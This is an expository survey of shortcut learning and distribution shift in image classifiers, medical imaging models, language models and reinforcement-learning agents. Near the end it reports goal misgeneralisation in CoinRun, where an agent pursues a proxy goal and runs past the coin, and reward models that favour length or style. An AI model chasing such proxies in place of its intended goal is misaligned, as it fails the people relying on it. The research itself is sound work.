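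A pair of ReLU units shows how the damage occurs. Let c be 1 for cows and -1 for camels, let b be the background signal, and let the network's score be ReLU(c + b) - ReLU(-c + b). With b = 0.5, a cow scores 1.5 and a camel -1.5. With b = -1, both animals score zero, so the network cannot tell them apart. In the full theorem, the loss approaches zero on the training distribution but remains substantial on the test distribution. The theorem concerns loss, not the number of wrong labels, and it assumes a severe shift in the background features, from positive values in training to negative ones in the test.

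Balancing the backgrounds would not prevent this failure, because the training data are already balanced. To look for it in practice, Zhang and colleagues started with pretrained networks such as CLIP, a vision-language model that performs well on unfamiliar data. They trained new networks of the same design to reproduce the originals' representations of ID images, then fitted linear classifiers to the representations. The copies had similar ID accuracy to the originals, but they were less robust on the ImageNet-based OOD tests. Effective robustness is OOD accuracy beyond what a model's ID accuracy would predict, and the copies closed only about half the gap in it between standard models and the originals.

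Zhang and colleagues argue that shortcuts can't explain the remaining gap, since any shortcut in an original network's representation should affect its copy equally. But the copying itself could introduce shortcuts. If the original recognises a cow by its outline, and most cows in the ID images stand on grass, the copy can reproduce much of the "cow" signal by detecting grass.

The evidence for the individual steps is more direct. Units in the trained copies responded to few classes, as the theory requires. A ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with a red border that was unrelated to the class also learned features with visibly different colours. These results make contamination plausible in deep networks, but they don't show how many of the networks' errors contamination causes.

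### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Researchers can also compare the training and test data themselves, without measuring any classifier's errors. Ye, Li and colleagues (2022), in *OoD-Bench*, distinguish two kinds of change in the features that don't determine the label. Diversity shift comes from feature values that occur in only one of the two environments, such as snow that appears only in the test photographs. Correlation shift comes from values that occur in both but have a different relation to the label. If p and p' are the training and test distributions, the definitions are

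$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac12 \int_{S} |p(z)-p'(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac12 \int_{T} \sqrt{p(z)\,p'(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-p'(y\mid z)|\,dz,$$

where S contains the values found in one environment only and T those found in both. Each measure ranges from 0 to 1.

If cows and camels are equally common, and so are grass and sand, the correlation shift works out as |q - q'|. Going from q = 0.95 to q = 0.5 gives 0.45, the same factor that multiplies the error gap in the pairing term. If every test photograph shows snow instead, the diversity shift is 1 and the correlation shift is 0. The all-green test of cats and dogs has a diversity shift of about 0.5 in tint, because blue has disappeared, and no correlation shift in tint. (None of these values is in the paper.)

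To estimate the shifts in real data, Ye and colleagues train a network to tell the two environments apart and compare how its features are distributed in each. They checked the method on Colored MNIST. As they made the test pairing of colour and digit more like the training pairing, the estimated correlation shift fell from 0.67 to 0, while the diversity shift stayed at 0. A test set of blue digits, a colour absent from training, gave a diversity shift of 0.93 and a correlation shift of 0.

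By this measure, diversity shift dominates in PACS and in Terra Incognita, the wildlife photographs from new camera locations. Correlation shift dominates in Colored MNIST and the version of CelebA they used. None of the 15 specialised training methods they compared did consistently better than ERM on both kinds of data set. Group DRO, for example, did better than ERM on Colored MNIST (32.5% to 29.9%) but worse on Terra Incognita (36.8% to 42.6%). A developer who mistakes diversity shift for correlation shift may therefore choose a method that makes the results worse.

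### Texture as the suspected shortcut

The best-known attempt to explain many test failures by one shortcut concerns texture. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Networks trained on ImageNet usually classified these images by texture, whereas people usually went by shape. A network's shape bias is the number of images it classifies by shape, divided by the number it classifies by either shape or texture. The 2019 paper suggested that a stronger shape bias would improve accuracy and robustness.

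*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that were trained differently. Keeping the architecture fixed matters because architecture can affect both shape bias and accuracy. Networks with a stronger shape bias had lower in-distribution accuracy. On ImageNet-A, a set of naturally difficult photographs, the most accurate network had a shape bias of only 0.17, compared with an average of 0.96 for people.

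Results on other tests depended on the type of training. Among networks that had undergone adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause errors, performance rose and then fell as shape bias increased. Among the rest, shape bias correlated only with accuracy on images such as sketches and cartoons, and only moderately. Gavrikov and Keuper also measured how networks use coarse and fine image detail, and found no single bias that explained generalisation as a whole. They caution that the adversarially trained networks had nearly identical settings, and that a bias that is insufficient alone may still help in combination with others. Their correlations also can't rule out that texture causes particular errors.

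Later work questions whether cue-conflict images measure reliance on texture at all. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the texture covers the background as well as the object and brings colour and pieces of shape with it. They instead removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs and measured the share of its original accuracy that each network kept:

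| What the edit suppressed | Standard ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| Texture, by smoothing | 80% |
| Overall shape, by shuffling a 3 × 3 grid of patches | 83% |
| Local shape, by shuffling a 6 × 6 grid of patches | 28% |

With local shape suppressed, people kept 76% of their accuracy and a ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62%. Much of the weakness therefore comes from the training rather than the architecture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape. But by their measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the finer shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The network might have lost much more accuracy if smoothing had removed texture as thoroughly as the shuffle removed shape.

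In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise both approaches. They point out that a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They also got contradictory results from cue-conflict scores. Networks with a stronger texture preference did better on ImageNet when only the training varied, but those with a stronger shape preference did better when only the architecture varied.

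On images that clearly show either a shape or a texture, sensitivity to both cues rose with ImageNet accuracy. ImageNet accuracy is an in-distribution measure, so this result doesn't show what causes out-of-distribution failures. Recognising a texture on its own is also different from relying on it when the shape is present. These studies give little support to the idea that networks fail on new images mainly because they rely on texture.

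### Testing the two causes separately

For backgrounds, a researcher can separate the causes by changing the pairing and the scenery in different tests. She cuts out a fixed set of animals and pastes them onto familiar and unfamiliar pictures of grass and sand, at both the old and the new agreement rate. With the error rates from the start of this section, the results would be:

| | Familiar scenes | New scenes |
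|---|---|---|
| Training pairing (q = 0.95) | 3.9% | 12% |
| Changed pairing (q = 0.5) | 21% | 30% |

Changing only the pairing adds 17.1 points, and changing only the scenes adds 8.1. Changing both adds 26.1, which is 0.9 more than the sum of the separate effects. Whether that 0.9 counts toward the pairing or the scenes depends on the order of subtraction.

The table doesn't show whether the training correlation contributed to the 8.1 points. To find out, the researcher needs to train a second classifier on the same animals and scenes with q = 0.5. If the new scenes raise its error just as much, the correlation is probably not responsible. For example, the network that Nagarajan and colleagues trained on balanced coloured lines still wasn't fully robust to changes in the lines, which correlation can't explain.

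A further test would show equal numbers of cows and camels against a background that never occurred in training, such as snow. If the classifier mislabels mainly the cows, it may be treating snow as sand, so its reliance on the ground is a likely cause of the errors. If it mislabels both animals about equally often, the snow may be making them hard to recognise or suppressing the units that detect them.

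## When removing a shortcut lowers test error and when it raises it

Retraining a classifier so that it no longer relies on the ground can lower or raise its test error, depending on where people use it. In Li's two-feature model, the shortcut rule's error exceeds the core rule's by (γ - ρ_test)/2, so removing the shortcut lowers test error when ρ_test is below γ and raises it when ρ_test is above γ. Developers rarely know ρ_test in advance, and it may differ between environments.

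If she wants the fewest errors overall, she only has to estimate its mean. The excess error changes in a straight line with ρ_test, so its average over all environments is

$$\frac{\gamma - \text{mean}(\rho_{\text{test}})}{2},$$

where each environment counts in proportion to the number of photographs that will come from it. If she wants to limit the error in the worst environment, she should compare γ with the lowest value of ρ_test instead.

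The two criteria can disagree, for example, when γ is again 0.55 and equal numbers of photographs will come from ten countries, with ρ_test at 0.70 in nine of them and -0.30 in the tenth. The results are calculated from the model and don't appear in Li's paper.

| | Shortcut rule | Core rule |
|---|---|---|
| Error in each of the nine countries | 15% | 22.5% |
| Error in the tenth country | 65% | 22.5% |
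| Average error | 20% | 22.5% |

The mean of ρ_test is 0.60, which is above γ, so keeping the shortcut lowers average error by 2.5 points. But the minimum is below γ, and removing the shortcut cuts the highest error from 65% to 22.5%. Removal would lower average error only if more than 15% of the photographs came from countries like the tenth.

The worst-case criterion depends on which environments the developer considers possible. If she allows for a complete reversal (ρ_test = -1), the core rule has the lower worst-case error, however weak the core feature is. At γ = 0.05, that rule is wrong on 47.5% of photographs in every environment, which is a high error rate to accept for protection against an environment that may not exist.

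Averaging also works for a classifier that relies only partly on the ground, because its error is linear in the agreement rate q. The developer can compare the average q with the q at which the classifier and the core rule have equal error, as long as the error rates themselves stay the same.

Knowing where a correlation comes from can help estimate ρ_test. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes world-induced correlations, such as the one between waterbirds and water, from sampling-induced ones, such as that between waterbirds and a photographer's signature. In new photographs, a world-induced correlation will probably persist to some extent, but a sampling-induced one may well vanish. If it does, ρ_test is zero and any informative core feature predicts the label better than the shortcut.

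### How removal can cost accuracy

In Li's model, removing a shortcut lowers accuracy only where the shortcut is the better predictor. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that removing one can lower accuracy even when the core features fully determine the answer and the shortcut adds no information. This happens when there are too few training examples to determine the effect of every core feature.

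In one of their examples, a model has to predict a number y from three core measurements and a shortcut s:

$$y = 2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3, \qquad s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3.$$

The only training example has z = (1, 0, 0), so y = 2 and s = 1. Training finds the smallest weights that fit this example. Without the shortcut, the model predicts $2z_1$. With the shortcut, it puts a weight of 1 on both $z_1$ and s, so it predicts $2z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$.

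The training example contains no information about $z_2$ and $z_3$, so the core model gives them zero weight. The shortcut happens to supply the right weight for $z_2$ and the wrong one for $z_3$. Removing it therefore raises the error for people who differ mainly in $z_2$ and lowers it for people who differ mainly in $z_3$. Khani and Liang prove that the relation between shortcut and target in the training and test data isn't enough to tell whether removal will help. Removal can raise the error even if the shortcut and target are independent in both datasets.

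They also trained small networks on 1,000 photographs to tell whether a celebrity is wearing lipstick. The shortcut was a separate yes-or-no input for earrings. These are averages over 50 runs:

| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with the earrings input | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
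| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the earrings input lowered accuracy by about 5.1 points on the aligned photographs, which show both or neither, and raised it by about 7.7 points on the conflicting ones. Accuracy fell overall because 68% of the photographs are aligned. If that share were below about 60%, removal would reduce the error (a calculation not in the paper). The network without the earrings input still received the photograph, where earrings may be visible, so it may still have used them.

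Removing a shortcut can change accuracy on a group far more than it changes average accuracy. When Khani and Liang replaced identity terms in online comments with a neutral token, a classifier's accuracy at recognising toxic comments fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. Among comments containing the word "gay", accuracy fell by 40 points on toxic ones and rose by 19 points on non-toxic ones. Part of the 40-point drop may reflect biased labels, since human raters had marked "username is gay" as toxic.

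Removing one shortcut can also increase reliance on another. If two shortcuts overlap, training divides the weight between them, and when one is removed, the other takes on some of its weight. In the lipstick task, a network with inputs for both hair colour and earrings was right on 37.0% of people wearing only earrings. Without the hair-colour input, accuracy on this group fell to 33.3%.

Khani and Liang recovered much of the lost accuracy with unlabelled data. They used the network with the earrings input to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a second network on those photographs without that input. The second network reached 83.2% accuracy overall and 58.7% on people wearing only earrings.

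### Protection against unforeseen shifts

People who favour removal can reply that a small loss on familiar data is worth accepting in exchange for protection against unfamiliar data. Khani and Liang's own work supports this reply. In their linear setting, the core model always has the lower error if the shortcut can take its worst value for each example. When they applied this test to the lipstick task, accuracy fell to 66.7% for the network with the earrings input and stayed at 82.5% for the network without it. The 66.7% figure is pessimistic, because the shortcut would not take its worst value for every photograph in any ordinary environment.

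A better argument for removal is that environments are hard to list in advance. A developer with data from only the nine similar countries would estimate the mean of ρ_test at 0.70 and have no reason to expect a country like the tenth. A hospital might also tolerate an error rate of 22.5% but not one of 65%. However, removing the ground protects only against changes in the ground, and a classifier that relies only on outlines has no other cue to use if they become harder to read.

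### What training-side remedies change

Training-side remedies change the two error rates in the identity $\text{error} = q \cdot e_a + (1 - q) \cdot e_c$, usually lowering $e_c$ but raising $e_a$ somewhat. They can't change $q$, which is a property of the test data.

Group reweighting makes conflicting examples count for more in the training loss. In Li's model with γ = 0.55 and ρ_train = 0.80, the classifier switches to the core rule when each conflicting example counts more than about 2.6 times, because the effective training correlation then falls below γ (a calculation from the model). The effect may fade in a network trained long enough to fit every example, because repeating examples doesn't change the max-margin classifier.

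Group DRO, a form of distributionally robust training, minimizes the worst-case loss over every possible mix of the groups. On Waterbirds, it therefore made more errors than ERM on the training mix but far fewer in the worst group.

Both methods require group labels, but ordinary training settings can also affect how much a network relies on a shortcut. One such setting is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the network's weights. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that large rates made networks more robust to shortcuts across many data sets, including some where only 2.5% of training examples conflicted with the shortcut. They attribute this partly to conflicting examples that the network gets wrong with high confidence. These examples are rare, but their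 loss is very large, so they may push the network away from the shortcut.

In the identity, a large learning rate lowers $e_c$ while ρ_train stays the same. Barsbey and colleagues mostly study tasks where the core feature predicts the label perfectly, so a model can in principle rely less on the shortcut without losing accuracy. If the core feature is noisy, the same change could raise the error wherever the shortcut still works.

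Weight decay seems to help only within a certain range. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) describes networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with an added shortcut of strength 0.95. Weak decay left the networks reliant on the shortcut, strong decay suppressed learning, and clean accuracy peaked between the two at about 58%. When the shortcut predicted every training label, clean accuracy at a moderate level of decay was 10.2%, about chance for ten classes. Weight decay apparently helps only when some training examples conflict with the shortcut.

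### Corrections that work at one hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether such corrections last in medical imaging. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, they trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston. Each network was trained to detect one of three conditions (an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung or fluid around the lungs) or the absence of any finding. The suspected shortcuts were age, race, sex, and race and sex combined. They compared ERM with five other methods, including group DRO, and tested the networks on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

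The fairness gap is the difference between two groups in how often the network misses disease. For enlarged hearts, ERM produced a gap of 20 points between patients aged 80 to 100 and those aged 18 to 40. Group DRO closed the gap on new X-rays from Boston and kept a similar AUC. So did DANN, which trains a network to remove group information from its representation.

The networks with the best AUC in Boston still tended to have the best AUC in the other collections, but the fairest networks in Boston were often no longer the fairest. The correlation between the fairness gaps in Boston and elsewhere was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs when the attribute was age, but -0.50 for collapsed lungs when it was race and sex combined. Of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had only a weak positive one.

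Correcting a model in training can equalise error rates between groups on one hospital's X-rays, but those rates may change by different amounts at another hospital. One network, trained on X-rays from Stanford to recognise healthy patients, had almost no gap in error rates between women and men there. In Boston, the share of sick patients it declared healthy rose by 3.9 points among women and 0.8 among men. Each rate is calculated only among sick patients of one sex, so a change in the proportion of women or of sick patients doesn't directly affect it. Either the X-rays within these groups differed between the hospitals, or the cut-off for a positive answer did, because Yang and colleagues set it separately for each data set.

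They also tried eight ways of choosing a network using only data from the training hospital in Boston. Across 42 combinations of data set, diagnosis and attribute, choosing the network that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps at other hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, DANN did best. The published p-values, some below 10⁻⁹⁰, are too small to come from 42 comparisons. They probably come from bootstrap resamples of the results, so they don't indicate how large the advantage is.

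At the training hospital, the fairer networks for detecting the absence of any finding also had lower average precision, and the reliability of their predicted probabilities differed more between groups. Yang and colleagues add that some demographic features are relevant to the diagnosis, as sex is to breast cancer, and that developers shouldn't remove all reliance on them. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* also reports fairness gaps in a model trained on images and text, and these were larger than the gaps among board-certified radiologists.

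### Clinical data with an added shortcut

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* measures predictive performance instead of fairness. One task used the records of 30,680 intensive-care patients to predict which of them would die in hospital. The researchers trained models with ERM and seven domain generalisation methods on three regions of the United States and tested them on the South. They then added an artificial shortcut, a column that matched the true outcome for a chosen share of patients, which was only 10% in the test region.

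| Average agreement in training | AUC of ERM | Highest AUC among the other seven methods |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.305 | 0.400 |
| 70% | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.872 |

Without the added column, ERM had an AUC of 0.879, so deleting the column would have helped far more than any of the seven methods at 90% agreement. Selecting the training settings on a separate group of patients for whom the column was uninformative also helped more than any of the seven methods, raising ERM's AUC at 90% agreement from 0.305 to 0.678.

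On real chest X-rays without an added shortcut, no method consistently beat ERM. For detecting pneumonia at a Spanish hospital, ERM trained on two American collections had an AUC of 0.718, and the best of the other methods reached 0.756. A network trained on the Spanish hospital's own X-rays reached 0.841.

Such a network may learn local shortcuts, but they do little harm as long as it is used only at that hospital and the correlations there persist. *An Empirical Framework* recommends considering this option, and suggests shortcut-avoiding methods mainly for models that will be used in very different places. *The Case for Local AI Development* makes a related argument about detecting tuberculosis and silicosis in southern Africa's former miners, since diagnostic accuracy falls when the patients differ from those in the training data.

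### Adapting to the test environment without labels

Local training needs labelled examples from the new environment. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) shows how a classifier can learn to use a shortcut correctly there from unlabelled examples. The method first trains a classifier that uses only core features, then uses it to label the new examples. Some of these pseudo-labels are wrong, but the method can correct for the errors if their rate is known.

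Suppose the outline is right for 75% of cows and 75% of camels, and that in the new country the outline classifier labels 70% of the animals on sand as cows. If $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_0$ are the shares of cows and camels that it labels correctly, the true share of cows on sand is

$$\frac{0.70 + \varepsilon_0 - 1}{\varepsilon_0 + \varepsilon_1 - 1} = \frac{0.45}{0.50} = 0.90.$$

The classifier has now learned that sand indicates a cow in this country. This example uses definite labels, while the published method uses probabilities. The classifier then combines the evidence from the outline and the ground. If the outline alone gives a 75% probability of a camel and the sand alone gives a 90% probability of a cow, the combined probability of a cow is 75%.

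Adapting the classifier to its environment changes its error rates but not q. Here q is 0.1, because only 10% of the animals stand on the ground expected from the training data. A classifier that follows the old shortcut has $e_a = 0$ and $e_c = 1$, so its error is 90%. Adaptation swaps these two rates, which lowers the error to 10%.

A training-side remedy has to choose one pair of error rates for every environment, whereas ideal adaptation chooses the better feature in each. With γ = 0.55, Li's model gives these errors (again a calculation not in his paper):

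| ρ_test | Shortcut rule | Core rule | Ideal adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 15% | 22.5% | 15% |
| 0.30 | 35% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| -0.30 | 65% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| -0.80 | 90% | 22.5% | 10% |

In the ten-country example, ideal adaptation would average about 15.8% error, less than either fixed rule, and its highest error would not exceed the core rule's.

Eastwood and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with the same structure as Li's model, with γ = 0.5 and a test-side correlation of -0.8. ERM was right on 9.9% of test examples, IRM on 74.9% and the adapted classifier on 89.2%. Training the ERM classifier on its own pseudo-labels didn't help, because the labels repeated its mistakes. On the PACS images, adaptation added two to three points. On Camelyon17, a set of tumour images, all methods did about equally well after proper tuning.

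The guarantee assumes that the core feature is informative, that its relation to the label stays the same, and that its mistakes are independent of the shortcut once the label is known. If cows on sand are harder to recognise by their outlines than cows on grass, the pseudo-labels will contain too many camels on sand, and the classifier may learn a connection that doesn't exist. The method still reached 88.6% on simulated data that violated the independence assumption, so mild violations may be tolerable. It also needs enough unlabelled examples from the new environment, so predictions for the first patients at a new hospital would still depend on whichever fixed rule the developer had chosen.

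## Shortcuts in language models, reward models and trained agents

With photographs of cows, someone can count how often the shortcut agrees with the label in the training data and in the test data. Neither count is easy to get for a language model, a network trained to continue text. The training data run to trillions of words, which no one has sorted by label and shortcut and which developers often keep secret. The test data are whatever users type, so the agreement rate q differs from one user to the next.

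In a language model, the training-side correlation is how strongly a feature of a request, such as its sentence pattern, goes with a particular answer in the training text. The test-side correlation, q, is the share of users' requests in which that feature points to the right answer. Researchers can rarely measure either, so they usually fix one or both by fine-tuning a model on sentences they wrote, collecting only questions on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, or building a game whose levels they control.

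### Sentence patterns and subject domains

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied whether language models associate syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech, with particular subject areas (domains). For example, "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, name, verb. In the paper's opening example, a model answers "France" to this question and also to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template but no meaning.

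To control the training-side correlation, they took facts from Wikipedia that link a subject to an object, such as Paris to France. They gave each kind of fact (country, genre, native language and so on) a sentence pattern of its own. For example, every country fact said that the subject "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the object. The wording was neutral, so it gave no hint of geography, but the pattern identified the kind of fact perfectly. They fine-tuned three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on 21,606 such examples, then changed the sentences in four ways:

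- synonym: the same pattern with words of similar meaning
- antonym: the same pattern with words of opposite meaning
- disfluent: the same pattern filled with random words
- paraphrase: the same meaning in a different pattern

They also put each fact into a sentence pattern from another domain, such as putting Paris and France into the sentence for genres. The table shows the share of correct completions for the versions of OLMo-2 trained to follow instructions, with sizes in billions of parameters (B).

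| Wording | 1B, own domain | 1B, other domain | 7B, own domain | 7B, other domain | 13B, own domain | 13B, other domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93% | 42% | 92% | 51% | 94% | 40% |
| Synonym | 91% | 40% | 91% | 43% | 93% | 42% |
| Antonym | 90% | 41% | 90% | 49% | 93% | 56% |
| Disfluent | 24% | 25% | 22% | 27% | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% | 44% | 75% | 63% | 84% | 50% |

Putting the same fact in another domain's sentence, with the exact wording, lowers accuracy by 41 to 54 points. Only the surrounding sentence has changed, so the drop shows both that the models rely on it and that they fail, in the sense of losing accuracy. Synonyms hardly change the result, so the models don't depend on particular words.

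It is less clear how much of the drop comes from the association with the wrong domain. A paraphrase also takes the fact out of its trained pattern, but doesn't put it in another domain's pattern. In the smallest model, the drop is 40 points with a paraphrase and 51 with another domain's pattern, so most of the loss may come from unfamiliar phrasing. In the largest model, the drops are 10 and 54 points, which is much better evidence for the association.

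The disfluent row counts against the simplest version of the claim. By the criteria of Shaib and colleagues, a model that relies on the sequence of parts of speech should still do well when random words fill a familiar pattern. Accuracy was 24% at most, so these models do not usually give the expected answer to prompts like "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The high scores on antonyms are also weak evidence that syntax overrides meaning, because every training sentence linked a subject to its object, and a model could ignore the words in between and still fit the training data.

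Shaib and colleagues then tested models that other developers had trained. They used prompts from FlanV2, a collection that inserts examples into fixed templates, for tasks such as judging the mood of a tweet. Records of which templates were paired with which examples in training may be impossible to obtain, so they inferred the pairings from the model's answers. If the model got an example right with a template, they counted that template as in-domain for the example, and otherwise as cross-domain. They then replaced words in the templates with synonyms. On the tweets, accuracy was 85% in-domain and 48% cross-domain for OLMo-2-7B, 100% and 44% for GPT-4o-mini, and 69% and 36% for GPT-4o. For Llama-4-Maverick, it was 33% in both.

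This way of sorting the templates nearly guarantees a gap. A synonym template resembles the original, so a model tends to get the same result on both, whatever made the original wording easy or hard. The gap shows that the answers depend on the wording, but not that a training-side correlation is the reason. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative because they can't confirm that those models were trained on FlanV2. They also didn't test any reasoning models.

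### Questions on which the shortcut misleads

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from the test side, with models that answer questions about pictures. They built a benchmark, SpuriVerse, from the errors of one model:

1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
2. Prompted to look for misleading features, GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to one, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. An umbrella, for instance, may suggest rain in a picture where the sun is shining.
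3. For each case, an image generator made ten new pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. The correct answer was the same for all twenty.
4. The researchers kept a case if the feature lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max by at least 30 points. This left 124 cases.

The fourth step is close to a direct test of reliance, although two generated pictures never differ in just one feature. The threshold is lenient, since 30 points is only three pictures out of ten. If a feature had no effect and each model got half of the pictures right, about a third of such cases would pass by chance in at least one of the three models. This calculation is not in the paper and assumes that the models' errors are independent. Given the human check, most of the 124 are likely real, but probably not all.

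Fifteen models scored between 15% and 38% on the original 124 pictures, where random guessing would score 40.7%. They scored 23% to 51% on the generated pictures with the misleading feature, and 64% to 85% on random questions from the same benchmarks. GPT-4o's 15% is low partly because the researchers chose the pictures from its errors.

All 124 pictures are conflicting examples, so these scores provide information about the error rate $e_c$ but not about q. The selection process provides some evidence about q, since the 124 cases are 0.2% of the questions that GPT-4o answered and about 1% of its errors. The true share must be higher because the filters discard doubtful cases, but the verified failures had little effect on average accuracy in the source benchmarks.

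Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on some of the misleading features and tested them on others. In the table, "Misleading" means original pictures whose features did not appear in fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, misleading | Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, ordinary | Llama-3.2-11B, misleading | Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
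| Original misleading pictures | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Generated misleading pictures | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Generated misleading and ordinary pictures | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Fine-tuning on generated pictures (third row) raises Qwen's score by 43.2 points on misleading questions but lowers it by 14 on ordinary ones, so it reduces total error only if more than about 24% of questions are misleading. The threshold for Llama, also calculated from the published scores, is about 30%. Few users are likely to ask that many misleading questions.

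Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene, and that their accuracy on ordinary pictures had depended partly on shortcuts. But training could instead have taught the models to avoid the obvious answer, because the most obvious cue pointed to a wrong answer in every generated picture used for fine-tuning. That rule would also explain the results, since it would work on new misleading pictures and fail on ordinary ones. Testing the fine-tuned models on the generated pictures without the misleading feature would help distinguish the two explanations, because the obvious answer is usually right in those pictures.

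A prompt telling models to describe possible spurious features before answering achieved part of the gain. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original pictures from 16.1% to 41.9% and Qwen's from 37.9% to 51.6%, while changing ordinary accuracy by two points or less.

### An agent that runs past the coin

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, and training strengthens the actions that lead to reward. Researchers can generate the environments, so they can set the training and test correlations exactly. The best-known case is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles.

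Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 game levels that always had a coin at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent keeps its skills in the new environment but behaves as though it had a different goal.

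In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. This training-side correlation was perfect, so nothing in training distinguished "go to the coin" from "go right". When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

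The share of coins collected understates how much the agent relies on moving right. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, by bumping into it. The agent's small advantage could come from avoiding enemies better. In one recorded level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin was in view behind the agent.

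Langosco and colleagues also measured reliance on shortcuts directly. During training, a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent went through the wall in all 114 cases where it reached it, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The two networks had therefore learned different shortcuts from the same levels, since the agent's movements depended on direction and the critic's estimates depended on the wall.

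In a successor, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, treat the two sides separately. They call a level distinguishing if pursuing the proxy goal (the end of the level) there can cost more than an amount C of the true reward. A share α of the training levels and a share β of the deployment levels are distinguishing. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, an agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most α on average in training, but it can lose more than

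$$\beta \cdot C$$

in deployment. With α = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.5, a loss of at most 0.01 in training becomes a loss of more than 0.5. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible reward may therefore produce such an agent. The theorem proves only that this can happen, since it doesn't describe which of the nearly optimal agents training will find.

In the experiments, nearly all deployment levels distinguished the proxy from the intended goal. With standard training, agents in two of three grid games pursued the proxy until about 10% of the training levels distinguished the two. In the third game, 1% was enough to stop agents from pursuing the proxy.

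Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training that concentrates on levels where the agent has high regret, meaning its reward falls far short of the best possible. An agent that ignores the true goal has high regret on distinguishing levels, so it gets trained on more of them. The best version pursued the true goal in all three games even when only 0.001% of the levels in the original mix were distinguishing. It used a program that calculated the best possible reward for each level, which real tasks seldom allow. One version with a cruder estimate of regret did worse than standard training in one game.

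*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether the details of training can predict behaviour in new environments. It compares agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 environments outside the training distribution.

### Length and style in reward models

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to score answers. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Quality is the core feature, but other features can also predict which answer people prefer. For example, longer answers often contain more useful information, so a reward model may learn to favour length itself.

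*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studied five style features, including the number of characters, paragraphs and exclamation marks. *One Bias After Another* (2026) studied a less obvious feature, the style of particular language models, by correlating reward models' scores with how typical each answer was of ten different language models. The average absolute correlation was only about 0.1, but every reward model had absolute correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with some language models' styles, which correspond to 4% to 16% of the variation in how a reward model ranks answers. These correlations don't show that the reward models rely on style, because some language models may write better answers.

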